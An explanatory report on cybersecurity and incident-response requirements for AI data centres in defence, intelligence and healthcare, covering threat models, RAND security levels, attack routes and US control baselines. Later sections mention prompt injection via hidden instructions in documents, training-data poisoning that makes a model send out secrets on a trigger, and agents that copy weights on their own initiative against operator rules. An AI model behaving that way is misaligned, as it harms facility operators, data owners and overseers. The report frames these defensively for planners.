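# Security-hardened AI data centres for defence, intelligence and healthcare: cybersecurity and incident-response requirements

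## What a security-hardened AI data centre is

An AI data centre is a facility for training AI models or running them for users. It holds dense racks of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, of which graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. A security-hardened AI data centre must keep its contents secret and keep working while capable attackers try to break in. No agreed definition specifies how capable an attacker it must withstand. The closest thing to an official target is in the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which says that data centres running AI on the government's most sensitive data must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is roughly the top of the five-level scale that the research organisation RAND uses.

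Such a facility holds two things worth stealing: the data users bring to it, such as war plans, intelligence reports or patient records, and the models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines without being monitored.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2026, divides the computing environment of these facilities into four zones. The access zone faces the outside world, the computing zone holds the accelerators, the storage zone holds the data and the models, and administrators run everything from the management zone. The draft is not binding and leaves the fence, the building, and the power and cooling plant to a companion effort, but it describes the computing environment in enough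 detail to serve as a guide.

### One request

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's history. The request arrives in the access zone, where the system checks who is asking and what that person may do. A server called an AI gateway then picks a machine to answer it. The gateway also counts tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), limits how many requests each user can send, and filters out prohibited content. Operators often have to log the question and answer here for audit. The log is also where they would notice an attacker trying to imitate the model by sending it many legitimate-looking questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, which requires no access to the original model's weights.

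The chosen machine is in the computing zone, with the weights already loaded into high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked memory packaged with the accelerator. During inference, the process of running a trained model to answer requests, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator often has to read the weights again, along with a cache of the conversation so far. Throughout this process, the memory of one chip holds both the model and the patient's details, and disk encryption does not protect them there. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not clear the memory properly afterwards, the next customer on that chip may be able to read what is left.

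In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for relevant documents, such as the patient's records, and gives them to the model with the question. The database may be in the storage zone or on the hospital's own computers. If it is at the hospital, the system must also connect out to the hospital to answer the question. The answer then leaves through the gateway.

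Administrators use the management zone, which the doctor never sees, to configure the machines and schedule work, and a security team uses it to watch for intruders. Administrators reach each server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the circuit board that can restart the server, change how it boots and install new firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. BMCs have their own network and don't depend on the operating system, so administrators can still use them when a server has crashed. For the same reason, an intruder who takes over a BMC is operating beneath most of the security software on the machine.

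### One training run

Training uses the same four zones for weeks or months at a time. Training data enters through a data transfer node, a machine in the access zone built to move bulk data quickly between external and internal storage. Some high-security facilities can cap the transfer speed in both directions, which would slow theft. The raw text, video or scanned documents go into object storage, a cheap and very large store in which each item has an identifier and a description instead of a place in a folder. The computing zone turns this material into tokens, and scheduling software in the management zone assigns accelerators to the job.

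Each accelerator then works on its own share, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges the result with the others to stay synchronised. This repeats many times, across tens of thousands of chips in the largest clusters. Ordinary office networking could not carry this traffic. Within a rack, chips exchange data over links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Between racks, the data travels over InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet, often with a technique that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly.

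Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. So the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart. Newer methods recompute only the lost piece of a step. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights as they stood at that moment, and the weights are what a thief most wants. An operator who saves checkpoints often and keeps them all fills the storage zone with copies of the weights.

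When the training run ends, the weights move to the machines that will serve users. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve that step, because a facility can put the wrong model into service by accident.

Security specialists group the risks under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, so an unauthorised copy of a checkpoint breaches it. Integrity means that data and models are what they should be. An attacker can compromise it by adding false examples to the training data. Defective chips can also compromise it, because some accelerators pass factory tests but later return wrong results without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. Availability means that the service is there when people need it. These three goals can conflict, as they do with checkpoints.

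### Why older kinds of facility are an imperfect guide

Ordinary data centres run thousands of mostly separate jobs, such as websites, payrolls and email, and their owners have traditionally secured them by inspecting the traffic that enters and leaves. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that this approach doesn't suit a training cluster, whose heaviest traffic runs between machines inside ("east-west") rather than across the perimeter ("north-south"). A perimeter firewall inspects almost none of this internal traffic. Inspecting it on the internal network is also hard because that network is built for speed, and Guo and Tomlinson list monitoring it among the unsolved problems. The Foundation recommends adapting existing general catalogues of security measures to AI clusters, and NIST is taking roughly the same approach.

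An AI data centre more closely resembles a scientific supercomputer, which also combines many computers into one giant machine. NIST defined the four zones and wrote security guidance for supercomputers before it did so for AI. The differences that matter for security are mostly in who has access. Scientists log in to a supercomputer to run simulations, whereas an AI data centre may take requests from applications all over the country, fetch documents from other organisations' systems while it answers, and rent out fractions of a single accelerator to different customers. Its access zone is therefore much more exposed, and there is more to monitor from its management zone.

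Simulations need very precise numbers, usually stored in 32 or 64 bits each, whereas AI can use 16 and increasingly 8. Designers adopted the smaller formats to increase speed and save power, but these formats also reduce the amount of data a thief would have to copy. A model with a trillion weights fills about four terabytes at 32 bits per number and about one terabyte at 8.

Renting to several customers creates a further problem, which Guo and Tomlinson call the "trust dilemma". Users want their data hidden from everyone else. The model's owner wants its weights hidden from both the users and the data centre's operator. The operator has to worry that a customer's code may be malicious. In a government facility, the user, model owner and operator may well be three different organisations, and a specification that protects only one of them will not satisfy the other two.

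### What defence, intelligence and healthcare each need

Armed forces need secrecy, and they need the service most when someone is trying to destroy it. A recent breach illustrates how much sensitive data one platform can hold. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported on 27 November that the intrusion could put a vast amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. Cloud One also carries command-and-control applications and runs across four commercial cloud providers, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). It is a general computing platform, not an AI data centre, but the case is relevant because AI gives an organisation one more reason to bring its data together.

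A data centre used in wartime may be physically attacked. In March 2026 drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, as Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. The Nation Thailand, in *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, cites a Reuters report that the strike in the Emirates was the first known case of military action disrupting a big US technology company's data centre. Amazon coped partly by moving customers' work to other regions. A classified system has far fewer alternatives, because its work can move only to another facility with the right approval.

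American planners have two responses, both at an early stage. The Action Plan recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. In November 2026 the Army offered developers leases at nine bases (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army will not consider a proposal for a data centre alone and prefers projects that bring their own power generation. These would be commercial facilities, however, and being on military land does not by itself qualify a computer to hold classified information.

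Intelligence agencies also need secrecy, and they need to separate secrets from one another. The most tightly held material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see it, so a high clearance alone does not entitle an analyst to read everything at that level. In the United States, this material must also stay in specially accredited rooms or buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Nuclear weapons information has its own rules. In June, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, opened a cloud with Amazon. It was the first cloud environment with agency-wide authorisation for Secret/Restricted Data, the category for secret nuclear information.

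AI is hard to compartmentalise because a model trained on two folders blends their contents, whereas a filing system can keep them apart. Guo and Tomlinson, writing about privacy law and sensitive unclassified government information, note how hard it is to prove that a model has not memorised or leaked sensitive material. The same reasoning surely applies with more force to secrets. An agency that takes separation seriously will probably end up using separate models or machines for separate compartments, and so lose much of the saving from sharing accelerators.

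Hospitals need to keep patient records private and services running while connected to many outside networks. A data centre that serves forty hospitals cannot use an air gap (no outside network connection), as a defence ministry might consider doing, because it has to connect to those hospitals. A weakness in any one hospital's network could then give attackers a way in. Outages also become more serious as the software does more. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists healthcare among the sectors where AI agents, programs that act without waiting for a person, already manage complex tasks, and argues that disrupting them can endanger vital national functions. It is therefore often sensible to plan how hospital wards will work if the model is unavailable for, say, six hours.

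### Where the demand came from

Until 2025 the US government had said little specifically about AI data centres. In January of that year, a White House executive order defined an AI data centre as one "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI". But the order was largely about energy, and President Trump revoked it six months later, according to New America, a Washington think tank. New America says officials had mostly treated AI data centres like any other data centres, with no separate cybersecurity requirements.

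The change came on 23 July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, quoted at the start of this section. One of its aims is to "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The plan argues that AI is already well suited to sifting raw intelligence and may become far more capable, so agencies will probably use it on some of their most sensitive data and will need data centres fit for that use. It recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and that agencies make more use of classified computing. These recommendations are policy and put no legal duty on anyone who runs a data centre.

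That passage does not mention hospitals. Elsewhere, the plan describes healthcare as slow to adopt AI, partly because it lacks clear standards for governing the technology and managing its risks. Anyone buying AI computing for hospitals in 2026 is therefore using work that the US government commissioned with intelligence agencies and the military in mind.

NIST took a year to do its part. It planned a public workshop for 22 and 23 July 2026 with the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, and its announcement of *Securing AI Data Center* links the effort to the Action Plan's demand for standards. Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out on 27 July, with comments due by 25 September. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as implementing the plan's request. That is partly right, but Guo and Tomlinson call their draft a foundation for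 later guidelines. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so NIST cannot regulate most of the facilities the White House asked for.

### What companies are selling

Vendors are already offering secure services ahead of the standards. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry to American defence contractors with security clearance. Contractors working on classified programmes have generally had to buy computers and run them on their own premises, which is slow and makes large AI models difficult to use. Amazon says the new service connects a contractor's existing secure site to its Secret-level region over a private dedicated line, and Amazon looks after the machines. The Defense Information Systems Agency has given the service a provisional authorisation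 at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems holding Secret information. Contractors still go through the same approval process as for classified systems on their own premises. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to move work onto the service.

Amazon, which sells the service, says that setting up a new classified environment now takes days instead of months. Washington Technology, in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026), reports that Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity across its government, secret and top-secret regions. Amazon has also announced a $1 billion programme of credits to draw intelligence agencies onto its cloud.

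On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to leading AI developers, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to put CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. Agencies would use the same technology as CoreWeave's commercial customers, for both training and inference. Leidos would help with accreditation, handle the security architecture and cyber operations, and adapt the system to each agency's work. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, judges that clearance, not chips, is in short supply, and this division of labour supports that view.

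Saying that the two companies "are building" may overstate their progress. CoreWeave's announcement (2026) describes what they "intend" and features that are "envisioned", gives no site, size or opening date, and makes deployment depend on agency requirements and federal appropriation priorities. The partners also hope to help unify the government's fragmented AI systems across multiple domains, which is a slightly awkward selling point because some of that fragmentation is deliberate.

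A buyer should therefore treat Amazon's as a running service with official approval and CoreWeave's as a plan. Amazon's approval is for holding Secret information in a cloud, under rules that apply to every kind of computing. It does not establish that the accelerators, the fast internal network or the stored checkpoints would withstand the kind of attacker described in the Action Plan.

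## Deciding which attackers the facility must withstand

The Action Plan's target, the most capable and determined states, is too vague to design for. It doesn't specify what the attacker wants, how long the attacker can keep trying, or whether every part of the facility needs the same protection. The buyer settles these points in a written threat model by listing what the facility holds, naming who might attack it, working out what each attacker wants, and then choosing a level of protection for each asset. The level comes last because a buyer who starts with it can easily spend heavily on guarding a model that anyone can download, while leaving patient records under ordinary protection.

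### What the facility has to lose

The list of assets starts with the weights, including every checkpoint and every fine-tuned version (one trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular job). Next comes the data in use, which includes questions, answers, retrieved documents and the logs of all these. The list also includes training data, and the administrators' passwords and encryption keys, which give access to everything else. The last asset is the service itself, which many people could disrupt even though it cannot be stolen.

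A good list also shows where each copy is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public services and a customer's own premises. It describes extra copies with weaker protection as one route to theft, and an otherwise careful operator can lose a model through one of them.

Attackers can have four different aims. Someone stealing model weights has to move terabytes out of the building, which makes the theft harder. Someone stealing the data being processed doesn't have this difficulty, because an order to move troops, for example, fits in a text message. Tampering with a model or its training data may not require taking anything out, and an attacker who can alter the data before it arrives may never need to enter the facility. An attacker who wants to stop the service can flood it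 with questions written to consume as much computation as possible, cut off the live data on which some models train, or attack the power and cooling, as Guo and Tomlinson point out.

RAND's scale covers only the theft of model weights. It deliberately leaves out integrity, availability and the secrecy of training data, and its list of attacks omits data poisoning. Many of the same measures help protect these too, but a vendor who advertises "SL4" tells a hospital very little about whether an intruder could read its records or shut down the service.

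### Who might attack

Criminals mostly want money, foreign intelligence services want secrets and AI models, and armed forces may want to be able to switch the facility off. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, has summarised the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment. According to that summary, China remains the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks, Russia is a persistent and advanced threat, and ransomware groups and politically motivated hackers are becoming more aggressive.

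Data centres particularly appeal to foreign states. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, points to the concentration of data from many sectors, control systems that an intruder can manipulate, and advanced chips that US export rules are meant to keep from adversaries. An adversary can also use the chips without breaking in, by renting them as a customer.

Some states break into networks years before they mean to do any damage, which security agencies call pre-positioning. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes how the group entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and did very little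 there. It had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

The group first studied the organisation and its IT staff. It usually got in through a flaw in a firewall, router or remote-access device facing the internet, then looked for an administrator's password. It used that password to copy the database holding the scrambled passwords of every account on the network, probably unscrambled them on its own machines, and logged in as an employee would. It rarely used malicious software. At one victim it seems to have copied the database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its passwords current. This behaviour is unusual for espionage, and the American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis. CISA lists manipulating the air conditioning in server rooms as one possibility. This would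 be an efficient way to stop an AI data centre, because each rack produces a lot of heat.

In April 2026, Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, and partners from nine other countries published *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (NCSC, 2026). It explains that China-linked groups hide by sending their traffic through large numbers of hijacked home routers and cameras, usually emerging from a device in the same region as the target. One of these networks, run by a Chinese company, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Blocking a fixed list of addresses does little against such a network because its addresses keep changing. In July, agencies warned of a continuing Russian government campaign against routers in critical infrastructure (Bosch, 2026, *Russian State-Backed Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers in Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*).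 In August, American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked devices for years against key sectors and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

Volt Typhoon's known victims were mainly utilities and carriers rather than AI data centres, but data centres buy their electricity, water and network connections from such organisations. Some of the victims were also small firms that serve larger ones. Planners of a defence facility should therefore assume in their threat model that a hostile state may already be inside a supplier's network when the facility opens.

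### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation, rather than by country. The same country can put more effort into one attack than another.

| Class | Typical attacker | Effort behind one operation | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some security skills, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
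| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional with their own tools, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or one employee with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, on a standard operation | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
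| OC5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps between OC levels are uneven. From OC3 to OC4, the attacker's budget rises only tenfold, but the attacker gains the powers of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND grouped insiders with organised crime in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

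Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, and comes with a sample list of measures. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, so that a failure in one does not expose the weights. SL5 is also defined more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment still needed development.

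The levels are voluntary, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A buyer who wants SL4 has to put the individual measures into the contract.

### The routes in, and how experts scored them

The 2024 study lists 38 routes, in nine groups, by which an attacker could reach weights. In July 2026 a second RAND team extended the method to algorithmic know-how, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Their report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 routes under the same nine headings.

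| Group | Routes to weights | Routes to know-how | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting a flaw the operator has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | Obtaining a secret key on which the login system relies |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | Finding a less protected copy |
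| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Leaving a small device in the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromising software the facility uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Getting a spy hired |
| Total | 38 | 44 | |

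The first four groups cover conventional hacking and contain 15 of the 38 routes to weights, but only 10 of the 44 routes to know-how. Unusual access, physical access and human intelligence together account for 15 of the routes to weights and 25 of the routes to know-how. Some of this shift comes from how finely each team divided its list, but the direction makes sense because an engineer can carry a method out of the building in their head. The new routes to know-how include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher out in conversation.

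A threat model should list know-how separately from weights, because stolen know-how lets a thief with the necessary chips and engineers build models, rather than only run the stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They allow an organisation to choose different levels for the two assets, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. At level 5, their measures for know-how include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A data centre specification cannot provide that protection by itself, because most of the know-how is held by researchers elsewhere.

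Both lists rest heavily on expert judgement. For the first, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It included a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts scored each class from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. As a starting rule, RAND placed each defensive measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. Eight of the routes were realistic only for OC4 and OC5.

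Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking but disagreed about the strongest states, where a defence or intelligence buyer most needs help. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The 2026 team had less to work with, converting yes-or-no ratings from 20 experts to a five-point scale. These scores can help a buyer decide what to fix first, but they are not measured probabilities.

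The scores also describe a single attempt, and a valuable facility will face more than one. Suppose it stops 95% of operations by one class of attacker. If it faces ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so it would help to estimate how many of those operations would target this facility.

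### What AI changes for the attacker

The five classes define attackers by people, weeks and dollars, and AI lets attackers do more with the same resources. The 2026 study reprints the 2024 definitions unchanged, but one capable person directing AI agents can now do some of the work that the table lists for a team of ten. WilmerHale sees AI tools expanding the capabilities of less sophisticated, non-state attackers in particular. A cautious buyer would move these attackers up a class and treat a skilled individual as OC3. States already had the staff, so they probably gain by running more operations at once.

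Attackers are already using AI against industrial equipment. In August 2026, CISA and the FBI warned of an AI-backed campaign against vulnerable Siemens S7 controllers in several industries, including energy and water. The attackers were developing scripts disguised as legitimate software, according to *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026). It is hard to judge how much the AI contributed, because crude attacks on such equipment also work. A month earlier, US authorities had warned that attackers were manipulating controllers exposed to the internet, causing disruption and financial losses, according to *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works* (Joshi, 2026). Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes another campaign against exposed control systems. Data centres use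 similar controllers to run pumps and chillers.

AI probably also leaves operators less time to install a fix. A skilled attacker can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against everyone who has not yet updated. Coding models can do much of that analysis. Slow patching was already dangerous. The SamSam ransomware of 2015 to 2018 used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, as RAND notes, and Volt Typhoon probably entered one victim through an unpatched firewall. Training clusters are harder to patch promptly because updating the machines can interrupt a run that has weeks to go.

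The facility's own AI systems are a newer worry. An agent that schedules jobs or searches documents holds passwords and permissions, much as an employee does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may accidentally show people material from compartments they are not authorised to access. They also warn that an attacker could poison training data so that a model collects or sends out secrets when it encounters a trigger. Security staff at leading AI companies regard both as growing concerns. An outsider might also hide instructions in a document that an agent will read.

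The simplest course is to place AI agents in OC3 with human insiders, since both have modest resources and a great deal of access. Agents are worse in one respect, because a single flaw can turn every copy of an agent against the facility at once, while a spy agency has to recruit employees one at a time.

### Three facilities, scored

The table below covers three invented facilities. The first is a defence cluster that runs a commercial developer's unpublished model on Secret planning documents. The second is an intelligence site where a small team fine-tunes a model on reports from human sources. The third serves forty hospitals with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download from its developer. Each cell gives the strongest attacker worth planning for and the harm if that attacker succeeds. The scores are illustrative judgements, and a real buyer would dispute several of them.

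| Attacker's aim | Defence inference cluster | Intelligence fine-tuning site | Hospital inference service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | OC4, serious | OC5, severe | No harm: the weights are public |
| Steal the data | OC5, severe | OC5, severe | OC3, severe |
| Tamper with the model or data | OC5, severe | OC5, serious | OC3, severe |
| Stop the service | OC5, severe | OC4, minor | OC3, severe |

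In the defence cluster, the weights belong to the developer. Stealing them would give a rival a strong model but no military plans. A hostile state would put its best effort into stealing the planning documents or causing an outage on the first day of a war. The buyer may reasonably ask for SL4 protection of the weights, but it also needs separate, stricter requirements for data and availability, which RAND's scale does not provide.

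The fine-tuned model at the intelligence site may have memorised details that identify a source, so its weights are as secret as the reports. An outage would set the team back some days. Together, these conditions make RAND's SL5 more achievable than it looks. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Serving users at that level of protection still needs research, but the fine-tuning site has no outside users. Its most dangerous attacker is probably a staff member whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or recruited.

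Guarding the hospitals' model weights against theft would waste money, because RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model. The operator still has to stop anyone from altering the weights, since a model that misreports a dose can kill a patient. Criminals are the most likely attackers, and those who use ransomware have a reason to stop the service as well as copy the records. The scores would change if the hospitals fine-tuned the model on patient records, because the weights would then become patient data. They would also change if the patients included soldiers or senior officials, because a foreign intelligence service may take an interest, and the operator should then plan for OC4.

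### Whether any facility can keep out a determined state

Some of RAND's own experts doubted that defence against OC5 is possible at all, and past breaches of American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft support their doubt. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It added that the known cases understate the problem, because most state operations never become public. On this view, what the Action Plan asks for cannot be achieved, and any money a buyer spends beyond what is needed to stop criminals is wasted.

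That conclusion goes too far, because even the most capable states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations. If a facility can defeat their standard operations, an attacker has to use one of its few OC5 operations there and neglect some other target. Many attackers will decide the facility isn't worth the effort.

How much a defence hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker can reuse. RAND points out that a state that has already found a flaw in a popular firewall needs very few resources to exploit it again. It needs far more to do something new for this one facility, such as recruiting one of a dozen people with access or defeating hardware that nobody else uses. Money spent on measures that force an attacker to do something new gives more protection than the same money spent on another widely sold product.

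Delaying an attacker is useful when the secret loses its value over time. A model's weights are worth less once better models exist, and a deployment plan is out of date once the troops have moved. Patient records and informants' names stay sensitive for decades, so a two-year delay achieves much less. Defenders also have to use the time to look for intruders, which Volt Typhoon's victims did not do effectively for five years. Delay helps least against an attacker who wants to cause an outage, because that attacker can break in early and wait. For the defence cluster, some of the money for keeping attackers out may be better spent on a second site that can take over the work.

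## Turning the threats into written requirements

A threat model produces judgements such as "OC5, severe" for the theft of an intelligence site's weights. Builders can't price a judgement like that or inspectors test it, so someone has to rewrite it as statements that an inspector can find true or false of a particular machine on a particular day. For US government systems, the starting point is nearly always SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a single measure, such as requiring two people to approve a dangerous command.

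### From an impact rating to a testable value

The owner first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Under federal rules, each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). For most civilian systems, the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system.

That rating determines the baseline, which is a standard set of controls. NIST publishes one each for systems rated low, moderate and high, and the moderate baseline has 287 controls. An overlay then adapts the baseline to one kind of system by adding controls, relaxing them or explaining how to apply them.

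Finally, the owner fills in the blanks that NIST left in many controls because it could not know every system. For instance, the control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions, and the owner specifies which actions.

How strict a requirement is depends largely on how the owner fills in these blanks. One control makes users log in again after a period the owner chooses. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of NIST's guidance for supercomputers, notes that operators often set this period to infinity because a login prompt can interrupt a long job. The control then remains on paper but has no effect. The draft suggests locking the user's screen instead.

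*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary draft for AI developers and the most demanding document in this field, gives specific figures for some requirements but not others. It requires employers to screen staff again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access, and calls for server racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. An inspector can check both requirements. It also requires organisations to test whether data can be smuggled out, but leaves them to decide how often.

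### What the existing American baselines cover

Five sets of requirements come up repeatedly in government contracts. All of them apply to computing in general.

| Baseline | What it covers | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services with unclassified federal data whose loss would do severe harm | Cloud companies that want federal agencies to put such data on their services |
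| Impact Level 5 | Cloud services with the Defense Department's more sensitive unclassified data | Cloud companies serving the department |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services with defence data classified up to Secret | Cloud companies serving the department |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems, in a cloud or on the owner's premises | The agencies that own those systems |
| SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified government information on a contractor's own computers | Contractors whose contracts include it |

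These baselines overlap. Thiergart and colleagues say that Impact Level 6 incorporates both FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, and they plan to build their complete standard on it. A buyer who asks for Impact Level 6 therefore gets much of the other two. A Top Secret system, however, needs more than any cloud level in the table provides.

CNSSI 1253, issued by the committee that sets rules for national security systems, keeps the three impact ratings separate, which can save a lot of money. The intelligence fine-tuning site in the previous section would rate high for confidentiality and integrity but probably low for availability. Under the civilian rule it would rate high on all three, and might have to pay for a standby site it does not need.

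SP 800-171 is the narrowest of the five. NIST derived it from the moderate baseline to protect only confidentiality, so a contractor could meet it in full and still have no plan for restarting a training run after losing its storage. Contractors may also need certification, which is a way of enforcing the standard.

The defence cluster in the previous section would use Impact Level 6 if a cloud company ran it, and CNSSI 1253 if the armed forces did. A private hospital network is not required to follow any of the five, but it could write FedRAMP High into its contract, since many large cloud companies already meet it. It would have to add its own health-privacy terms.

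### Where the baselines fail for AI

In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation applied the most widely used standards to a data centre with a single owner and a single tenant that trains frontier models. It looked at NIST's documents, ISO/IEC 27001 (the international standard for managing information security), SOC 2 (a type of audit report that cloud companies give their customers) and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It found that many of the controls still apply and remain the foundation of any specification. But the standards were not written with AI training in mind, so developers either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent basis for judging the result.

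Internal traffic is the clearest case where a standard control fails. SP 800-53's boundary control requires the operator to monitor and control communications at "key internal managed interfaces", which in practice means firewalls, gateways and similar devices. There is no such inspection point among the accelerators, so the operator has to write a compensating control, which reduces the same risk by another means.

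Supercomputer centres have two such substitutes, and neither transfers well. Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic on users' connections from outside, so that the original can flow at full speed. Copying everything the accelerators exchange would need a second network almost as fast as the first. Guo and colleagues also suggest a private internal network that outsiders cannot address, but this does little against an intruder who has taken over a machine inside.

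Checkpoints are another gap. The Foundation wants owners to list weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, and to protect the machines that store checkpoints as some of the most privileged in the building. SP 800-53 has no entry for checkpoints, just as it has none for payrolls, but its controls on encryption, integrity and backup can apply to any information that the owner names. The gap is therefore probably narrower than it sounds. The danger is that an owner following normal practice will not think to name checkpoints.

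The Foundation found no common terms for weight theft, checkpoint tampering or training-run sabotage, and this gap affects contracts. Suppose a contract requires the operator to report any "security incident" within 24 hours, and a checkpoint turns out to be corrupt. The cause may be a defective chip or tampering by a foreign intelligence service, and the operator can argue that it had nothing to report until it knew which.

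US agencies have since filled part of this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices published in October, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. SI stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies now use for all AI. The definition excludes anything an attacker directed the agent to do. It may cover an agent that copies a model's weights on its own initiative, but it does not cover a spy who copies them, and there is still no agreed name for that kind of theft.

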